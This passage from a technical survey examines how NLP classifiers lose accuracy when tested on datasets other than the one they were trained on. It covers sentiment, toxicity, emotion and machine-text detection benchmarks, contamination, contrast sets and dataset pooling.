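Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by taking a task's domains from one dataset where possible. But two of their tasks combine separate datasets. The sentiment task adds airline reviews to Amazon reviews, and the task on sentiment towards particular aspects merges several collections. These two tasks have the largest average drops for fine-tuned models. Differences in labelling may be part of the reason, although the texts also differ more.

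In sentiment analysis, the neutral class is the hardest to classify. On SST's test set, Potts and colleagues' first model had F1 scores of 89.0 for positive sentences, 84.1 for negative ones and 43.5 for neutral ones. Its training data included phrases from SST, so an unfamiliar dataset cannot explain the low neutral score. The model also did much worse on three-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon than on positive or negative reviews. This fits their relabelling of SST, which suggested that a middle rating can mean either mixed feelings or no feelings.

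They then fine-tuned this model on increasingly large samples from DynaSent, where "neutral" means that a sentence conveys no sentiment. Its F1 score on DynaSent's neutral sentences rose steadily, while its scores on the neutral examples in SST, Yelp and Amazon fell sharply. Scores on positive and negative examples stayed high. If "neutral" had meant the same thing in all four datasets, training on DynaSent should have raised the neutral scores on the other three, or at least lowered them less.

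Datasets also differ in how they treat texts on which annotators disagree. DynaSent, for example, excludes the most disputed sentences from its test set. Such filtering can have a large effect on scores. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), language models' F1 scores were 0.34 to 0.44 lower on texts with disputed labels than on texts with full agreement. Disputed texts may be harder to understand, but some of the models' "errors" probably match one annotator's reading. A dataset that keeps disputed texts will look harder than one that discards them, even if both come from the same website.

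### Dividing a drop without a second model

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to study a drop when there are enough labelled target examples to test a model but not to train one. They first train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Its predictions identify the inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the source and in the target, its weight in this shared group is proportional to

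p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input that occurs in only one dataset has a weight of zero. The method then compares the model's error rate at four points. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Inputs | Labels | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All source inputs | Source | 10% | – |
| Shared inputs | Source | 13% | 3 points |
| Shared inputs | Target | 18% | 5 points |
| All target inputs | Target | 25% | 7 points |

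The 3 points come from shared inputs being harder than the source's average input, and giving those shared inputs more weight in training may help. The 5 points come from a change in how labels relate to inputs, and correcting for it may require new labels or extra information about each input. The remaining 7 points come from inputs that are rare or absent in the source, so the developer should collect more of them.

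Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite images. The method is harder to apply to SST-2 and IMDb, because a classifier can perfectly separate the texts of the two datasets, which leaves no shared texts to compare. It can instead compare summaries of the inputs, such as embeddings. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which develops a related method, suggests using embeddings or human-readable concepts for text and says that applying its method directly to text needs more work. But a critic's sentence and a viewer's review can have similar embeddings and still differ in other ways. The 5 points in the example would then include the effects of some of those differences as well as any change in the labelling rules.

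### Comparing IMDb with three-class SST

IMDb has no neutral class, so a classifier trained on it predicts only "positive" or "negative". The three-class version of SST's test set that Potts and colleagues used has 909 positive, 912 negative and 389 neutral sentences. An IMDb classifier that labeled every positive and negative sentence correctly would score only 1,821 / 2,210 = 82.4%. The 17.6 points lost on neutral sentences would not measure how well sentiment classification transfers from IMDb to SST. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues ruled out IMDb as a source dataset for their three-class benchmark.

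A model trained to label text positive, negative or neutral is wrong every time it answers "neutral" on IMDb, which has only positive and negative labels. The tester can avoid this by ignoring the neutral class and taking the more probable of the other two labels.

Comparing accuracy on two datasets can also mislead when only one has neutral examples. Yuan and colleagues' model, trained on Amazon reviews, was 92.69% accurate on IMDb and 75.16% accurate on three-class SST. Their SST test set has 1,067 sentences. If it includes all 389 neutral ones, and the model was as accurate on the rest as on IMDb, then an accuracy of about 45% on the neutral sentences would explain the whole gap. That accuracy is plausible given the F1 score of 43.5 in Potts and colleagues' test. The lower score on SST is therefore weak evidence that the model finds short sentences by critics harder to classify than long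 reviews.

Even "three-class SST" can mean different things. The software library AllenNLP combines SST's two negative labels into one class and its two positive labels into another. Yuan and colleagues instead discarded the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences, keeping only the very positive, very negative and neutral ones. This probably makes their version easier, so its scores are not comparable with those on the full test set.

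The fairest comparison removes the neutral sentences from SST and uses two classes throughout, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Those two labels are fairly stable among readers. When Potts and colleagues relabelled 872 sentences, only seven switched from one label to the other. Some mismatch remains, because SST-2 keeps mildly positive and mildly negative sentences while IMDb excludes reviews rated five or six out of ten.

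A three-class comparison would require new labels. The *Large Movie Review Dataset* also contains 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which span all ratings but are provided without them. Annotators could label a sample of these reviews and a sample of SST sentences as positive, negative or neutral, using the same instructions for both. They could also label some of the reviews with known ratings, which would show how often readers disagree with the writer's star rating.

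## How much accuracy models lose across datasets

The loss depends on the model as well as the two datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues showed this in 2020 by testing several generations of models on SST-2 and IMDb. The simplest was a bag-of-words model. Others took fixed word vectors from word2vec or GloVe and either averaged them or passed them to a neural network. One such network was the LSTM, a *recurrent* network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. The newest models were pretrained Transformers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

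| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 81.4 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

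The LSTM with word2vec came within 2 points of BERT-base on IMDb's own test set, but fell 24 points behind when both models were trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. Comparing them only on IMDb would have given little sign of this gap. The same network with GloVe vectors scored 16 points higher on SST-2, so the choice of vectors mattered a great deal, though some of that 16-point difference may be due to luck in training.

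The bag-of-words model lost about 7 points in each direction, less than the LSTM with word2vec. From IMDb to SST-2, its target drop is only 2.3 points (80.6 − 78.3), half of RoBERTa's, because a bag-of-words model learns little from SST-2. The model was still wrong on more than a fifth of SST-2 sentences, compared with 9% for RoBERTa.

Hendrycks and colleagues could not fully explain why pretraining helps. The amount of text does not explain it on its own, since GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. They suggest that the diversity of the text and the method of pretraining both matter. Another likely reason is that BERT's whole network is pretrained. GloVe supplies only one vector per word, so the LSTM has to learn from labelled reviews how words combine.

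### Model size, distillation and pretraining data

Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones in these tests. BERT-large's source drop from SST-2 to IMDb was 5.3 points, compared with 4.4 for BERT-base. From IMDb to SST-2, both lost 4.3 points. Across the twelve changes of cuisine on Yelp, both lost less than 1 point on average. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern for ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, and concluded that size does not improve robustness in language tasks as it does in computer vision. BERT-large was still about a point more accurate than BERT-base on each unfamiliar set of film reviews.

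Calderon and colleagues later found the opposite. Larger fine-tuned models scored higher on both familiar and unfamiliar domains and had smaller drops, especially in classification. Their evidence is better on this point because they compared up to four sizes of the same model and used every domain as both source and target, so differences in difficulty between domains cancelled out on average. Among prompted models, size tended to help, but not always. The 13-billion-parameter version of Orca, an open model from 2023, lost 0.3 points on sentiment and the 7-billion version lost 1.7, but the larger one lost more on inference.

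More training data raised scores on both source and target, but it reduced the drop only in classification and increased it in tasks where the model writes text. Calderon and colleagues suggest that extra source examples fit a model more closely to the source.

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it can reduce robustness, which is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. They base the warning on DistilBERT's source drop from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, which was larger than BERT-base's, though the two models' target drops were almost the same. DistilBERT also did worse than BERT-base when the genre of the inference examples changed, but on Yelp it scored slightly higher on unfamiliar cuisines than on familiar ones.

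The main evidence for diverse pretraining comes from RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT-large and lost less accuracy when trained on either SST-2 or IMDb and tested on the other. Their training methods also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Newer evidence also gives only weak support. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained several models on machine-written examples and tested them on real tweets. On Arabic tweets, a model pretrained on Twitter text scored 0.520 and a larger general model scored 0.503. On English tweets, the larger general model did better.

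### How source and target scores rise together

A single drop in accuracy between datasets describes one model at one point in its training. Yuan and colleagues studied how a model's score on a target dataset changes as its score on the source dataset improves. They varied the model's size, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the share of parameters that fine-tuning could change. They plotted each model's source score against its target score for the pairs of datasets in their benchmark, BOSS, which covers five tasks.

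For sentiment, named entities and most of the toxicity tests, the points lay close to a straight line:

target score = α + β · source score

The slope β was below 1, so each extra point on the source brought less than a point on the target. Rearranging gives the source drop:

source drop = (1 − β) · source score − α

The drop therefore grows as the model improves. For a rough estimate of the slopes, suppose a model starts by guessing among three sentiment labels, which scores 33.3% on every dataset. Yuan and colleagues' T5-large reached 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST and 47.4% on DynaSent. Plotted against Amazon accuracy, a straight line from guessing to those scores has a slope of 0.73 for SST and 0.24 for DynaSent. Another point on Amazon would then add about a quarter of a point on DynaSent and widen the drop by about three quarters of a point, even though the model had improved on both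 datasets. This may partly explain why BERT-large looked no more robust than BERT-base.

In question answering, the line relating scores on two datasets had a bend. As models improved on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, their scores on harder questions about the same kind of passage rose slowly at first. Past a certain point, small gains on SQuAD brought large gains on the harder set. Yuan and colleagues think that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and later learn more of the task itself.

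In natural language inference, as accuracy on MultiNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to mislead models, fell and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues argue that middling models have learned to look for words shared by the premise and hypothesis, while weak models have not yet learned this and strong ones rely on it less. However, accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%, and guessing gives about 33%, so even the strongest of these models had learned little that was useful on ANLI.

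One pair of datasets fitted none of these patterns. The source was Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and the target was AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by altering such comments until a model misclassified them. Models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to models relying more, as they improve on Civil Comments, on shortcuts that the alterations remove.

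Different proportions of toxic comments may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. T0-3B, without any examples in its prompt, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These are about the scores to expect if T0-3B called nearly everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called nearly nothing toxic, and roughly a tenth of Civil Comments and four fifths of AdvCivil were toxic. A classifier that learned from Civil Comments to answer "toxic" less often would then gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil, regardless of what it had learned about language.

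### Five methods for improving robustness

Yuan and colleagues also tested five training methods that other researchers proposed to make models more robust. The table gives accuracy for models trained on Amazon reviews.

| Method | How it works | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| EDA | Adds copies of texts with words replaced, inserted, moved or deleted | 91.66 | 46.39 | 48.02 | 75.82 |
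| FreeLB | Disturbs the embeddings slightly in ways that raise the model's error | 91.39 | 47.94 | 47.88 | 76.66 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 91.02 | 46.20 | 50.11 | 76.76 |
| Label smoothing | Discourages complete confidence in any label | 90.19 | 47.31 | 46.35 | 76.19 |
| Ensemble | Uses a second model to absorb the shortcuts | 50.72 | 41.83 | 54.98 | 63.36 |

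Focal loss had the highest average over the three target datasets, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.2 points. The ensemble gained 5 points on SemEval but lost 40 on Amazon. FreeLB was the most useful method across all five tasks, improving 13 of the 20 results. In every task, each method failed to help on at least one dataset.

The comparison may be unfair to the methods, because the baseline may be a larger model. Yuan and colleagues say they used T5-base for these tests, but the scores for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. The result still fits the pattern in the table, since none of these methods gives the model any texts that resemble tweets or single sentences from critics.

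### Fine-tuned and prompted models in 2023

Replacing fine-tuning with prompting had a much larger effect. The next table compares Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned T5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 85.63 | 74.46 | 68.33 | 77.04 |
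| GPT-3.5, examples from Amazon | 87.75 | 77.18 | 65.26 | 75.07 |
| GPT-3.5, examples from the target | – | 79.10 | 66.79 | 74.95 |

The fine-tuned T5 outperformed GPT-3.5 on Amazon, and the two were about equal on SST. GPT-3.5 was far ahead on DynaSent and SemEval. T5 was at a disadvantage on DynaSent because the dataset's builders had selected or written sentences to make a similar fine-tuned model fail.

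Comparing the last two rows gives an estimate of the target drop for prompting. Replacing the Amazon examples with examples from the target raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.9 points on DynaSent and 1.5 on SemEval and did not change it on SST, so the source of the examples hardly mattered. Even with target examples, GPT-3.5 was still wrong on about a third of SemEval's tweets. Hard texts and disagreements over what counts as neutral are more likely causes of these errors than a failure to transfer from product reviews.

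The toxicity results were less consistent. On Civil Comments, the fine-tuned model was 88.6% accurate, while GPT-3.5 reached 76.1% without examples and 60.2% with them. On ToxiGen, a set of subtly toxic statements written by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 with examples reached 76.1% and the fine-tuned model 65.7%. On Implicit Hate, a set of tweets that often express hatred indirectly, GPT-3.5 with examples reached 54.7% and the fine-tuned model 62.3%. Definitions of "toxic" vary between datasets even more than definitions of "positive", so some of these gaps probably reflect the labelling rules.

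Calderon and colleagues found a similar advantage for prompting on sentiment, where GPT-4's worst target drop was 2.0 points and the best fine-tuned model's was 10.2. But on unfamiliar domains, the fine-tuned model still beat GPT-4 by 89.0 to 86.0 on inference and by 83.5 to 71.1 on question answering. Smaller drops help users little if the model starts from a much lower score.

### Emotion datasets in 2026

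All these models are now old, and there seem to be few comparable cross-dataset results for sentiment or toxicity from current ones. The nearest recent evidence concerns emotion analysis, which asks whether a text expresses anger, joy, fear and so on. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, collected 48 emotion datasets in English and German, trained models on each, and tested every model on every dataset with comparable labels. The results use a *transfer ratio*:

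transfer ratio = ST / TT

The ratio uses ST and TT, the same scores that define the target drop, to express that drop in relative terms. If a model trained on the target dataset has an F1 score of 0.50 and one trained on another dataset has 0.30, the ratio is 60%.

| Model | Same kind of text | Different kind of text, English only |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 61% | 51% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 65% | 55% |
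| DeBERTa | 67% | 57% |

Even when both datasets contained the same kind of text, such as tweets, the median loss was about a third of the score that training on the target dataset would have given. At the median, pretrained models kept only 4 to 6 points more of that score than bag-of-words models did.

Differences in labelling are a likely reason for such large losses. One dataset of news headlines records both the emotions of people in the news and those of readers. In predicting readers' emotions, a model trained on the emotions of people in the news reached only 49% of the score of a model trained on readers' emotions, though the headlines came from the same collection. Losses were much smaller for *valence* and *arousal*, numerical ratings of how pleasant and how intense a feeling is. Models kept 86% to 90% of the correlation with human ratings that a model trained on the target data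 achieved. Valence is close to what sentiment analysis measures, so losses between sentiment datasets are probably closer to those for these ratings than to those for named emotions.

Klinger also prompted eight open language models without giving them examples. On anger, fear, joy and sadness, Llama 3.3 70B averaged an F1 score of 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 of models fine-tuned on each dataset. On all the labels the datasets share, the three largest language models reached only about 90% of the fine-tuned models' scores. They fell furthest behind on "no emotion". Datasets differ in what they count as no emotion, and Klinger notes that a prompt can hardly convey such a convention. The neutral class poses the same problem in sentiment analysis.

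Small fine-tuned models also remain in use because they are faster and need less hardware. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 6 texts a second on four data-centre processors, while one of Klinger's models, trained on many datasets combined, labelled more than 1,200 a second on a single consumer graphics card. The combined model came close to the specialised models on datasets it had been trained on, but when Klinger left one dataset out of its training, its score on that dataset fell from 89% to 69% of the specialised model's. That was still better than the 54% typical of a model trained on one other dataset.

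### Whether a public dataset can still be out of distribution

SST has been public since 2013, and film reviews appear online beside their star ratings, so a language model trained on much of the web may have seen both the texts and the answers. A tester can check whether IMDb differs from the examples in the prompt, but usually can't check whether it differs from the pretraining text.

If a model has seen the test data during training, a problem known as *contamination*, its drop can look larger or smaller than it really is. Suppose a model would be 85% accurate on both datasets if it had seen neither. If it has memorised enough answers from the source to score 95% there, it will show a 10-point source drop that has nothing to do with style or topic. If it has memorised answers from the target instead, a real drop may disappear. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may owe part of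 its lead in their comparison to having seen the target datasets. They consider a shift in time the only kind that a tester can confirm, by using data published after the model's training ended.

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects with questions from the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. They used 500 questions from 1983 to 2023 and the 30 from 2024, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. They rewrote each question in a new setting, such as the growth of two plants, and made three more versions with typing errors or irrelevant text, all without changing the right answer.

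After the rewriting, scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the old questions and 11.8% on the new ones, as proportions of the original scores. OpenAI's o1-preview went from 74.2% to 65.9% on the old questions and from 50.0% to 48.4% on the new. Rewriting alone should have affected both sets about equally, and Huang and colleagues conclude that models had seen some of the old questions.

Contamination plausibly explains some of the drop, but the figures do not show how much. With only thirty questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The scoring also exaggerates the drops, because half of a question's score depends on the worst result among its three disturbed versions. Even if the disturbances had no effect, a model that solves such a question on 90% of independent attempts would solve all three versions only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

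Using new film reviews in a sentiment test would avoid memorised answers, but the reviews might not differ in distribution from older ones, because a review from this month may read just like one from ten years ago. To study a change of style, a tester needs two sets of recent texts, one in the familiar style and one in a different style.

### Fine-tuning on other people's prompts

Seegmiller and Preum's tests on real chatbot prompts, described earlier, covered 192 combinations of training and test data. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 27 training sets each, producing 81 models, and compared each with a matched model trained on prompts like those in the test.

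The reported "73% average loss" is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the unmatched model lost, as judged by GPT-4o. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of the answers were wrong. A model could lose every comparison because each of its answers was slightly worse and still be nearly as useful as its rival.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
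|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding or because some comparisons produced no usable verdict. For changes over time, the unmatched model also won 37% of the comparisons, which makes its loss rate less serious. The results for user groups and locations are far more lopsided. Better training data for one group cannot alone explain them, because each group served as both source and target, and the matched model won almost everywhere.

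Repeated prompts may explain part of the matched model's advantage. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, but a matched model could still have been trained on near-copies. If so, the test has the same weakness as a random split of a dataset with near-duplicates. Using a larger model did not help, since the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost about as often as the 7-billion version.

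### Detectors of machine-written text

The largest recent losses come from classifiers meant to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They rely mainly on style, which changes with the dataset, so they are likely to lose more accuracy than sentiment classifiers. Detectors that Xia and colleagues trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give about 50% if the classes were balanced.

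Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four simple classifiers on countable features such as sentence length, punctuation and number of paragraphs. They used two datasets from detection competitions. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING has shorter texts from a wider range of sources. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

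| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost lost almost 30 points when trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING, but nothing in the reverse direction. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety produces more robust classifiers, though it may also be a harder test. The target drops fit the second explanation better. From PAN CLEF to COLING, they are 11.3 points for XGBoost and only 0.2 for the support vector machine. From COLING to PAN CLEF, they are 18.4 and 19.3 points, so training on the target would have helped more in the direction that seemed to cause no loss.

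The F1 scores also make the classifiers look better than they are. If a share p of the texts is machine-written, a detector that labels every text as machine-written has an F1 score of 2p / (1 + p). About 63% of the texts in COLING and 64% in PAN CLEF are machine-written, so this detector would score about 77% and 78%. Most of the cross-dataset scores are no more than 2 points above these figures, and several are below them. Even on COLING itself, the random forest labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as machine-written. It relied heavily on the number of paragraphs. The human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, compared with one for those it misclassified.

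More powerful classifiers have the same problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa detector on each of four detection benchmarks. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then measured the percentage of machine texts it caught, which would be 1% for random guessing.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
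|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE (ten kinds of text) | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID (academic writing) | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE (five kinds of text) | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

The detector trained on peer reviews caught nearly every machine-written review but almost none of the machine-written text in MAGE. Training on varied text did not guarantee accuracy on other datasets either. The MAGE detector, trained on ten kinds of text from 27 language models, caught 3.8% of the machine-written text in FAID.

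One possible remedy is to train on several benchmarks at once. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks combined and tested them on a fourth, repeating this with each of the four held out in turn. The scores below are AUCs, and the last column is for the best of the three detectors they trained on combined data.

| Benchmark left out | Trained on it | Best detector trained on one other | Trained on the other three |
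|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling did not remove the problem. On MAGE, the pooled detector was only a little better than guessing, and on FAID it was clearly worse than a detector trained on MIRAGE alone. The gain on MIRAGE may come from the larger version of RoBERTa, because a pooled detector of the smaller size scored 0.827. Pooling still has an advantage for a developer without labels for the target, who cannot know which single benchmark will transfer best, because a poor choice can be much worse than the pooled detector.

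A detector can also have a high AUC and still mislabel most human texts. In a milder test, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. The average AUC was 0.934, but the detectors gave 60.4% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. With an ordinary threshold, they would label most of the human texts as machine-written. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it stays high as long as most machine texts get higher probabilities than the human ones.

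A few labelled examples from the new kind of text helped somewhat. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the original detectors caught 58.8% of machine texts on average. Shen and colleagues trained a version that could adapt quickly and gave it ten human and ten machine texts of the new kind. This version caught 62.5%. Combining it with the original detector raised the figure to 69.0%, still below the 80.1% that the MAGE detector achieved when its training data included every kind of text in the test.

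## Drawing variation from other datasets of the same task

A dataset's creator can add some of the missing variation before anyone trains on the data. Mishra and colleagues advise creators of contrast sets to "go beyond the common patterns found in a dataset" and take patterns from other datasets for the same task. They repeated this advice in 2022 but did not test it in either paper. The evidence for it comes from other researchers' work on contrast sets, combining datasets and generating text.

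### What contrast sets keep fixed

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that experts take examples from a finished test set and edit each one slightly, usually so that the right label changes. In one of their IMDb reviews, the jokes are "copious" but the film fails to connect with its audience. In the edited version the jokes are "hilarious", the connection is deep, and the label changes from negative to positive. The invented critic's sentence about the robbery film needs only four new words to become negative:

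> A slack, clumsy heist picture that wastes its actors and forgets when to leave.

*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model labels every version correctly. BERT correctly labeled 93.8% of the original IMDb reviews and 84.2% of the 488 edited ones, and it labeled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People scored about the same on the original reviews (94.3%) and the edited ones (93.9%), so the edits did not make the reviews harder to understand.

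BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs it failed. If its 93.8% accuracy on originals applies to the same reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited, BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong, so in nearly every failed pair it gave both versions the same label.

After the edit, the critic's sentence is still one sentence of 14 words, about a film, in a critic's style. Gardner and colleagues want edits to be this small so that accidental cues in the original survive but now point to the wrong label. A model that relies on those cues then makes a mistake. They also say that the purpose of a contrast set "is not to introduce new challenges", which is hard to reconcile with Mishra and colleagues' advice. If an editor turned the critic's sentence into a negative review of 150 words in a viewer's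 style, and a model got it wrong, nobody could tell whether the change of opinion, length or style was responsible.

A creator can follow both pieces of advice by first writing or finding a new starting text in the borrowed style, then making a small edit to it. Comparing consistency on pairs in the old and borrowed styles then shows whether the style matters.

Gardner and colleagues did something similar with DROP, a set of reading comprehension questions that often involve numbers. Its questions about American football frequently required several steps of reasoning, but its other questions did not, so they added steps to those by borrowing patterns from the same dataset's training data. A model with an F1 score of 79.9 on the original test scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and 47.3 on questions in which they had changed the order of events.

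A creator can use a separate dataset in four main ways: keep it as a test set, pool it with other training data, select the parts closest to a target, or write new examples that resemble it.

### Keeping another dataset as a test set

The simplest option is to reserve the other dataset for a final cross-dataset test. The creator needs a labelled dataset for the same task and a way to match its labels to their own. The test gives a single score on text the creator did not help collect.

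Yuan and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing such datasets. For sentiment analysis, they searched two dataset websites and an archive of language-processing papers, excluded datasets released before 2010, and ended up with the seven compared earlier. To choose a source dataset from these, they ruled out DSC and IMDb, which have no neutral class, and SemEval and SST, which have fewer than 10,000 examples per class. Of the remaining three, Amazon, Yelp and the deliberately misleading DynaSent, they chose Amazon because its reviews cover 29 product categories.

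They chose at most one target dataset from each source of text, looking for low similarity to Amazon and giving priority to datasets on which a model trained on Amazon lost the most accuracy. DynaSent and SemEval were each the only candidate from their source. Of the two film datasets, they chose SST over IMDb because it was slightly less similar to Amazon and the model did much worse on it.

The criteria can conflict. For toxicity detection, Yuan and colleagues rejected two datasets because their similarity to the source, Civil Comments, was too high, at 76 and 80. But they kept AdvCivil, their altered version of Civil Comments, despite a similarity of 95, because they wanted a dataset designed to mislead models. The procedure is also less suited to testing how a change of style affects a classifier. Such a test should keep the topic fixed, which makes SST-2 and IMDb a useful pair, but the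 rule of one dataset per source and the preference for low similarity both discourage such pairs.

A reserved dataset is useful only if it stays separate from the training data. Yuan and colleagues found that DocNLI, a collection of inference examples built from existing datasets, contained examples from ANLI, another candidate, and removed those examples. Sentiment datasets can overlap too. Many of DynaSent's sentences come from Yelp reviews, so if a model is trained on DynaSent and tested on Yelp, parts of the test reviews may already be in its training data. Comparing whole texts would miss this overlap because a single sentence does not match a full review, so the check has to look for shared sentences or long runs of shared words.

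People can also adapt a system to a test set without training on it, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition for question-answering systems that guarded against this by dividing 18 datasets into three groups of six. Competitors trained on the first group, received some development examples from the second, and did not know which datasets were in the third until the competition was over. Within each dataset, no passage appeared in both the development and test parts.

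To put 18 datasets into one format, Fisch and colleagues required every answer to be a run of words in the passage, so they removed the DROP questions whose answers were not in the text. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by deleting the wrong options, and acknowledge that some of these questions may now have more than one right answer. They checked random examples by hand. Because of these changes, the same model may score differently on a converted dataset than on the original.

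### Pooling datasets for training

Pooling means training one model on several datasets at once. The creator converts the datasets to a common format and label set, removes duplicates, limits how many examples each dataset contributes so that the largest doesn't dominate, and shuffles the rest together.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, tested this on ten reading comprehension datasets. They compared training on 75,000 questions pooled from five large datasets, 15,000 from each, with training on 75,000 questions from a single dataset. The table shows the percentage of a BERT-based model's answers that exactly match the right one on five smaller datasets. In the last column, the model trained on the pool and then on up to 15,000 examples from the target dataset.

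| Target | Target only | Best single source | Pool | Pool, then target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ (Google queries) | 30.8 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 42.6 |
| CWQ (complex questions) | 27.1 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 30.6 |
| ComQA (questions from an advice site) | 51.6 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 53.3 |
| DROP (questions about quantities) | 17.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 17.9 |
| WikiHop (machine-made questions) | 52.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 50.5 |

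Without any target examples, training on the pool beat training on the best single source only on ComQA, but it came close on the other targets. The best source varied by target and can't be known before testing, so pooling helps by removing the need to choose, much as it did for detectors of machine-written text. The pool still did far worse than training on the target itself, except on CQ, which has only 1,300 training examples.

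Pooling was more useful as a first stage of training. It raised the final score on four of the five targets, by almost 12 points on CQ and by 1 to 4 points on the other three. Talmor and Berant then trained a larger version of BERT on 375,000 questions, 75,000 from each of the five large datasets. On four of those five, it scored 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than the same model trained on that dataset alone. Part of that gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

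Their results also show that adding datasets can lower accuracy. Training DocQA, an older model, on the pool before the target reduced its final score on three of the five small targets, including a fall from 45.2 to 39.1 on ComQA. The BERT model lost 2.4 points on WikiHop, though its target-only version may have trained on more than 15,000 WikiHop examples. They also used each of the five large datasets as a target, training both models on up to 75,000 of its examples. Training first on the most closely related dataset still helped in five of the ten cases. In the other five, training on the target alone was better once 30,000 to 50,000 target examples were available.

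Pooling therefore makes most sense when the target has few or no labelled examples. The competition that Fisch and colleagues ran adds little evidence for or against pooling, because every team had the same six training datasets. The winning system averaged an F1 score of 72.5 on the 12 datasets outside the training pool, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT baseline, but it used newer pretrained models.

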